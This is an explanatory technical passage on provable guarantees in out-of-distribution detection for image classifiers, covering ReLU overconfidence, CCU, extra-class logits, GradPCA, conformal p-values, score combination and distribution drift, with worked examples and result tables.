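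The theorem requires that no two logits have the same slopes within a region. If the logits were x + 1 and x for large x, they would always differ by 1 and the confidence would stay at 0.731. Hein and colleagues find this hard to imagine in a normally trained network. Dividing the logits by a constant is a common way to reduce overconfidence, but the confidence still approaches 1 as x grows. With a constant of 1,000, it reaches 0.993 at x = 5,000 instead of x = 5.

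Images cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data, because their colour values lie between 0 and 1. If the brightest value in an image is 0.8, multiplying the image by more than 1.25 takes it out of the valid range, perhaps long before the confidence approaches 1. Hein and colleagues therefore note that the theorem does not directly apply to images. A classifier can still be overconfident about images of house numbers, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The theorem is more relevant to inputs without a fixed range, such as sensor readings that a fault can multiply by a thousand.

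The design of some networks also prevents it. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network for each input, keeps the logits bounded. But bounded logits don't guarantee low confidence, because a difference of 10 between two logits can still give a confidence of 0.99995.

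### Lowering confidence far away

One remedy is to average the predictions of many plausible settings of the network's weights, as in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020). "Fixes" is too strong, because the confidence far from the training data then tends to a constant below 1 that need not be low, as a follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), explains. For example, if 98% of the weight settings predict one class far out in some direction and the rest predict the other class, the average confidence approaches 98%.

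#### Certified Certain Uncertainty

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, make the confidence fall to its minimum. Their method, Certified Certain Uncertainty or CCU, fits one density model p_in to the training images and another, p_out, to a collection of example outliers. If c(y|x) is the classifier's probability for class y and K is the number of classes, the final probability is

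[p_in(x) · c(y|x) + λ · p_out(x) / K] / [p_in(x) + λ · p_out(x)].

The constant λ, set to 1, is the assumed ratio of outliers to in-distribution inputs. Where p_out is much larger than p_in, every class gets a probability close to 1/K, whatever the classifier's output. ProoD later used the same kind of mixture, with a trained discriminator instead of two densities.

Each density is a sum of 100 bell curves, and training keeps every curve in p_out at least twice as wide as every curve in p_in. Wider curves fall more slowly, so p_out must be much larger than p_in far from the training data. Suppose there are two classes and one input dimension, and each density is a single bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for p_in and 2 for p_out.

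| Distance from the centre | p_in / p_out | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.833 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.654 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.502 |

For any ε above zero, the theorem gives an explicit distance from the training data beyond which the confidence is at most (1 + ε)/K. The example outliers affect this distance, but the bound holds even for later outliers that do not resemble them.

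This guarantee covers some valid images, unlike the theorem about ReLU networks. Meinke and Hein took 200 images of uniform noise and certified a ball around each in which, with ten classes, CCU's confidence stays below 11%. They then searched the same balls for images that other detectors fail to detect. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, outlier exposure had an AUROC of 0.988 on the unaltered noise and 0 on the images the search found. ACET, which trains on perturbed outliers, still had an AUROC of 0.999 on the images found for it, but it has no proven guarantee.

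The guarantee does not help with outliers close to the training data. A photograph of a pickup truck is about as close to the training photographs as a new photograph of a truck, so the theorem allows high confidence on both. On CIFAR-100 images, CCU had an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.953 for outlier exposure. Like outlier exposure, CCU trains its classifier on example outliers, which probably accounts for most of its success on such images.

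#### An extra class

Rashid and colleagues add a class for outliers and give it a logit that must eventually exceed the others. If g₁, g₂ and so on are the network's last internal features, an ordinary logit is a weighted sum of them. The extra logit is a weighted sum of their squares,

w₁g₁² + w₂g₂² + … + b,

with every weight positive. When the features grow in proportion to the distance, the ordinary logits grow at most in proportion to it as well, while the extra logit grows with its square.

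In the example with logits max(0, x) and max(0, −x), let the extra logit be 0.1x² − 3. At x = 20 it is 37, while the first class's logit is 20, so the extra class gets nearly all the probability. But at x = 5 it is only −0.5, and the first class's confidence is still 0.989. The extra class has the largest logit only beyond x = 12.4, and the theorem does not give the distance at which this happens for a trained network.

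Rashid and colleagues prove that the confidence in the original classes cannot tend to 1 for any network with this extra class. For ReLU networks, they also prove that the extra class gets the highest confidence far along almost every ray. The second proof assumes that no two features have the same slopes in a region. This assumption fails if two units are switched off there, but the argument still works as long as at least one feature keeps growing.

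To test this, they multiplied random images by 10,000. They also tested the detectors on six ordinary outlier datasets. The table shows the average share of outliers each detector accepted at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, far away | CIFAR-10, ordinary outliers | CIFAR-100, far away | CIFAR-100, ordinary outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier confidence | 100% | 51.1% | 100% | 77.2% |
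| Outlier exposure | 100% | 11.7% | 100% | 60.2% |
| Extra class, ordinary logit | 20% | 5.7% | 20% | 27.5% |
| Extra class, squared features | 0% | 6.0% | 0% | 25.9% |
| Bell curves fitted to features | 0% | 38.0% | 0% | 66.0% |

The two extra-class detectors do almost equally well on ordinary outliers, although only the one with squared features has a guarantee. Their success there comes from training the extra class on 300,000 example outliers. The bell curves catch everything far away but do much worse on ordinary outliers than either extra-class detector. The 20% figures are averages over five trained networks, with an error of 20 points, as would happen if one network accepted every far-away image and the other four accepted none. A guarantee is useful because it rules out such occasional failures.

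### A subspace that in-distribution features never leave

GradPCA, the detector from Seleznova and colleagues, has a different kind of certificate, for inputs outside the support of P. GradPCA represents an input x by a feature vector h(x), which lists how much a small change in each weight would change the network's output. In a well-trained classifier with C classes, the feature vectors of in-distribution inputs lie close to a subspace with about C dimensions, even though the network may have millions of weights.

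Let S be the average of h(x)h(x)ᵀ over P. The columns of S span the subspace that contains the feature vectors of in-distribution inputs. If h(x) lies outside this subspace and h is continuous at x, then x is provably an outlier. If x were not an outlier, P would produce inputs very close to x with positive probability, and their features would also lie outside the subspace, which is a contradiction.

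Suppose there are two features, and the second is always twice the first for in-distribution inputs. An input with features (2, 1) is certainly an outlier because it is off this line. An input with features (2, 4) is on the line, but it could be either in-distribution or an outlier. The certificate can therefore show that an input is an outlier, but not that it is in-distribution. A detector that flagged only certified outliers would raise no false alarms, but it might miss every outlier.

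#### Allowing for estimation error

The builder has to estimate S from training images. Let ε be a limit on the estimation error, measured as the largest amount by which the error matrix can stretch a vector of length 1. Let λ be the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of S, which measures how strongly the features extend in the weakest direction of the subspace. If S has rank C, an input is provably an outlier when

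share of the squared length of h(x) inside the estimated subspace < 1 − 2ε/(λ − ε).

With λ = 1 and ε = 0.05, the share must be below 0.895. If the estimated line in the example is the true one, the features (2, 1) have a share of 0.64 and qualify. The features (1, 3) have a share of 0.98 and no longer qualify, although they are also off the line. Once ε reaches a third of λ, the right-hand side of the condition is zero, so no features can qualify.

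A builder does not know S and so cannot know ε. The gradients of a real network also have rank C only approximately. In experiments, GradPCA flags inputs whose share falls below a chosen threshold. This rule is reasonable but unproven. With a pre-trained CIFAR-100 classifier, GradPCA's AUROC ranged from 0.873 to 0.992 over six outlier datasets.

#### Certifying everything or nothing

The certificate covers every outlier if the features put all in-distribution inputs in one direction and all other inputs in a perpendicular one. Anyone with such features could already tell outliers from in-distribution inputs. In Seleznova and colleagues' example of the best case, outliers have a feature vector of zero, but this does not meet their condition because a zero vector has no component outside the subspace.

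At the other extreme, the certificate covers nothing if in-distribution features span the whole feature space. This happens with classifier logits. For example, the ten logits of a CIFAR-10 classifier typically vary in all ten dimensions on ordinary photographs, so no image can have logits outside the space they span. Seleznova and colleagues prove that the certificate can work only if the features of all possible inputs span more dimensions than those of in-distribution inputs. Even then, the features of a near outlier may lie within the space spanned by in-distribution features, where the certificate does not cover it.

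### Ranking a score among held-out images

A builder can limit the false-alarm rate of any detector without knowing anything about the outliers. The method needs n in-distribution images that nobody used to build or tune the detector, called the calibration set. For a new input, the conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1).

If the new input also comes from P, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. With 999 calibration images, the probability that its score is among the top 50 of 1,000 is 5%. Flagging inputs with p ≤ 0.05 therefore gives a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, and this bound does not depend on the outliers.

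The smallest possible p-value with 999 calibration images is 0.001, even for an input that looks nothing like them. A detector built for a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 therefore needs at least 9,999 calibration images, because with fewer it can never flag anything.

The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the builder might have drawn. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) discusses how much the true rate varies from one set to another. If scores never tie, the true rate follows a beta distribution, which gives these values for a nominal rate of 5%.

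| Calibration images | Smallest p-value | True false-alarm rate, for 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.01 | 1.7% to 10.0% |
| 999 | 0.001 | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | 4.6% to 5.4% |

A builder with only one calibration set may want a stronger guarantee. Bates and colleagues raise the p-values so that they are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration images, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038. This correction reduces false alarms from an unlucky calibration set, but the detector also catches fewer outliers.

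#### When outliers are rare

If one input in a thousand is an outlier, a false-alarm rate of 5% produces far more false alarms than correct alarms. Bates and colleagues prove that the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can keep the average share of flagged inputs that are in-distribution to at most 5%. It sorts the p-values of m inputs, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.05 · k/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

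This requires many calibration images. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 inputs are outliers, and that all of them score higher than every calibration image. The procedure can flag 100 inputs only if their p-values are 0.00005 or less, which requires at least 19,999 calibration images. With that many, it would flag the 100 outliers and on average about five familiar images. With only 999, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, and the procedure would flag inputs with that p-value only if there were at least 2,000 of them. There would be about 200, so it would almost certainly flag nothing.

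#### Why there is no guaranteed detection rate

A p-value can be valid even when the detector's score is poor. A detector that scores inputs at random still gives valid p-values, but it catches only 5% of outliers at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Converting scores into p-values does not change the order of the inputs, apart from creating ties. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) states that a detection rate cannot be guaranteed without prior information about the possible out-distributions.

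*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows how far the two rates can diverge. It tested WARDEN, a detector with certified limits on false alarms, against an adversary that moved each outlier's features towards those of the nearest in-distribution example.

| Share of the distance moved | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.8% | 61.5% |
| 25% | 4.9% | 21.6% |
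| 50% | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| 75% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The certificates held throughout, but detection fell by two thirds when the outliers were moved a quarter of the way to an in-distribution example. From halfway onwards, the detector caught fewer outliers than random flagging would have. Any detector may struggle to recognise outliers moved most of the way, but that does not explain the drop at a quarter of the way.

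### Combining several scores

Every score misses some out-of-distribution inputs, so a builder may want to use several at once. *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues, 2022) combines the typicality test for generative models with a score test. The score test measures the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters, which shows how strongly adding the input to the training data would change the model.

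They convert both scores to p-values and combine them with Fisher's method. For two independent tests, the combined p-value is q(1 − ln q), where q is the product of the two p-values. Two p-values of 0.08 give 0.039, so at the 5% level the combination flags an input that neither test flags alone. But p-values of 0.01 and 0.9 give 0.051, so the combination accepts an input that the first test alone would flag.

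The table shows AUROCs on single images for three of their models.

| Model | In-distribution and outliers | Typicality | Score test | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ with dropout | Clothing, handwritten digits | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.937 |
| Glow trained with RMSProp | Clothing, handwritten digits | 0.481 | 0.911 | 0.860 |
| Hierarchical autoencoder | CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.868 | 0.734 | 0.860 |

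The combination clearly beats both tests only in the first row. In the second, typicality performs slightly worse than chance and lowers the combination's score, but the combination still performs far better than typicality alone. None of the methods reached an AUROC of 0.60 on CIFAR-100 images with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data.

Two scores can also miss the same change in the data. For a bell-shaped distribution centred on the origin, both scores depend only on an input's distance from the origin. Combining them therefore cannot detect a change that moves every input onto a diagonal line but keeps its distance from the origin the same.

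Fisher's method guarantees the nominal false-alarm rate only if the tests are independent. Combining a score with an exact copy of itself would raise the rate from a nominal 5% to 9.3%. The method can also fail when it combines p-values from different inputs to test whether a batch contains any outliers, because p-values computed from the same calibration set are not independent. Bates and colleagues show that with large samples and three times as many test inputs as calibration images, the false-alarm rate rises from a nominal 5% to 20.5%.

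#### Spreading detection across more kinds of outlier

Magesh and colleagues use a rule that works for any dependence between scores. They compute K conformal p-values for one input, sort them from smallest to largest, and flag the input if for any i the i-th smallest is at most

α · i / (K · C), where C = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K).

The sum in C allows for dependence between the scores, and the factor 1 + ε allows for an unlucky calibration set. If that set is large enough, the false-alarm rate is at most α with a chosen high probability. These corrections make the threshold strict. With eleven scores, α = 0.10 and ε = 1, a single score can trigger an alarm on its own only if its p-value is at most 0.0015, whereas a detector using only that score could flag an input at 0.10.

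Magesh and colleagues illustrate the benefit of separate tests with an example of two independent scores, each following a standard normal distribution on in-distribution inputs. For independent scores C can be 1, so the rule flags an input if either p-value is at most 0.025 or both are at most 0.05. The table gives detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate when outliers shift the average scores by the stated amounts.

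| Shift in the two scores | First score only | Sum of the scores | Separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2, +2 | 64% | 88% | 78% |
| +2, 0 | 64% | 41% | 53% |
| 0, +2 | 5% | 41% | 53% |
| +2, −2 | 64% | 5% | 52% |
| −2, −2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Separate tests are the best method only in the third row, but they are the only method that catches at least half of the outliers in each of the first four rows. All three methods miss outliers that lower both scores.

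Magesh and colleagues tested detectors on four outlier datasets, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and a false-alarm rate of 10%. A combination of eleven scores from a ResNet-34 classifier caught 97.0% to 98.0% of the outliers, depending on the dataset. Mahalanobis distance from one layer caught 82.8% to 91.0%, and an energy score computed from the classifier's outputs caught 73.2% to 81.2%.

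Adding more scores did not always improve detection. For another network, DenseNet, a combination of Mahalanobis and energy scores detected 98.1% of ImageNet images. Adding scores based on correlations between features lowered this to 97.2%, but raised detection of house numbers from 94.0% to 94.6%. The steadier results are encouraging, but they were measured on only four datasets, and the theorem covers only false alarms.

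### When in-distribution data drift

Conformal p-values assume that calibration images and new in-distribution images come from the same distribution. A new camera or a change of season can break this assumption even with no outliers. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes that even benign drift breaks it. *ConformalGuard* (2026) bounds the false-alarm rate by α + ε, where ε is the total variation distance between the old and new in-distribution data.

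Suppose that 10% of the calibration photographs show night scenes, and that this share rises to 40% after deployment. If the night scenes and day scenes themselves stay the same, ε is 0.3, and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% could rise to at most 35%. This particular drift can raise the rate only to 20%, which happens if the detector flags half of the night scenes and no day scenes.

If the builder knows or can estimate how the proportions have changed, weighting the calibration images can correct for the change. Each night scene would get a weight of 4 and each day scene a weight of 2/3. *ConfHit* (2026) describes extensions of conformal p-values to this kind of shift. But no weighting helps if the new camera produces images unlike anything in the calibration set.

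Collecting a new calibration set also works if someone checks that it contains only in-distribution images. Adding incoming images automatically is risky. In the experiments in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, outliers made up 5% or 10% of the incoming data but more than 90% of what a detector without safeguards added to its reference set.

Even a lasting change can come to look normal this way. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) points out that p-values become uniform again as data from after the change accumulate in the reference set. Suppose a detector has stored 1,000 scores and every score after the change is higher than all of them. The first input after the change gets the smallest possible p-value. Once the detector has also stored 9,000 of the new scores, the p-values of further inputs are spread almost evenly between 0 and 0.9, and the detector flags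 only about 5.6% of those inputs at the 5% level.
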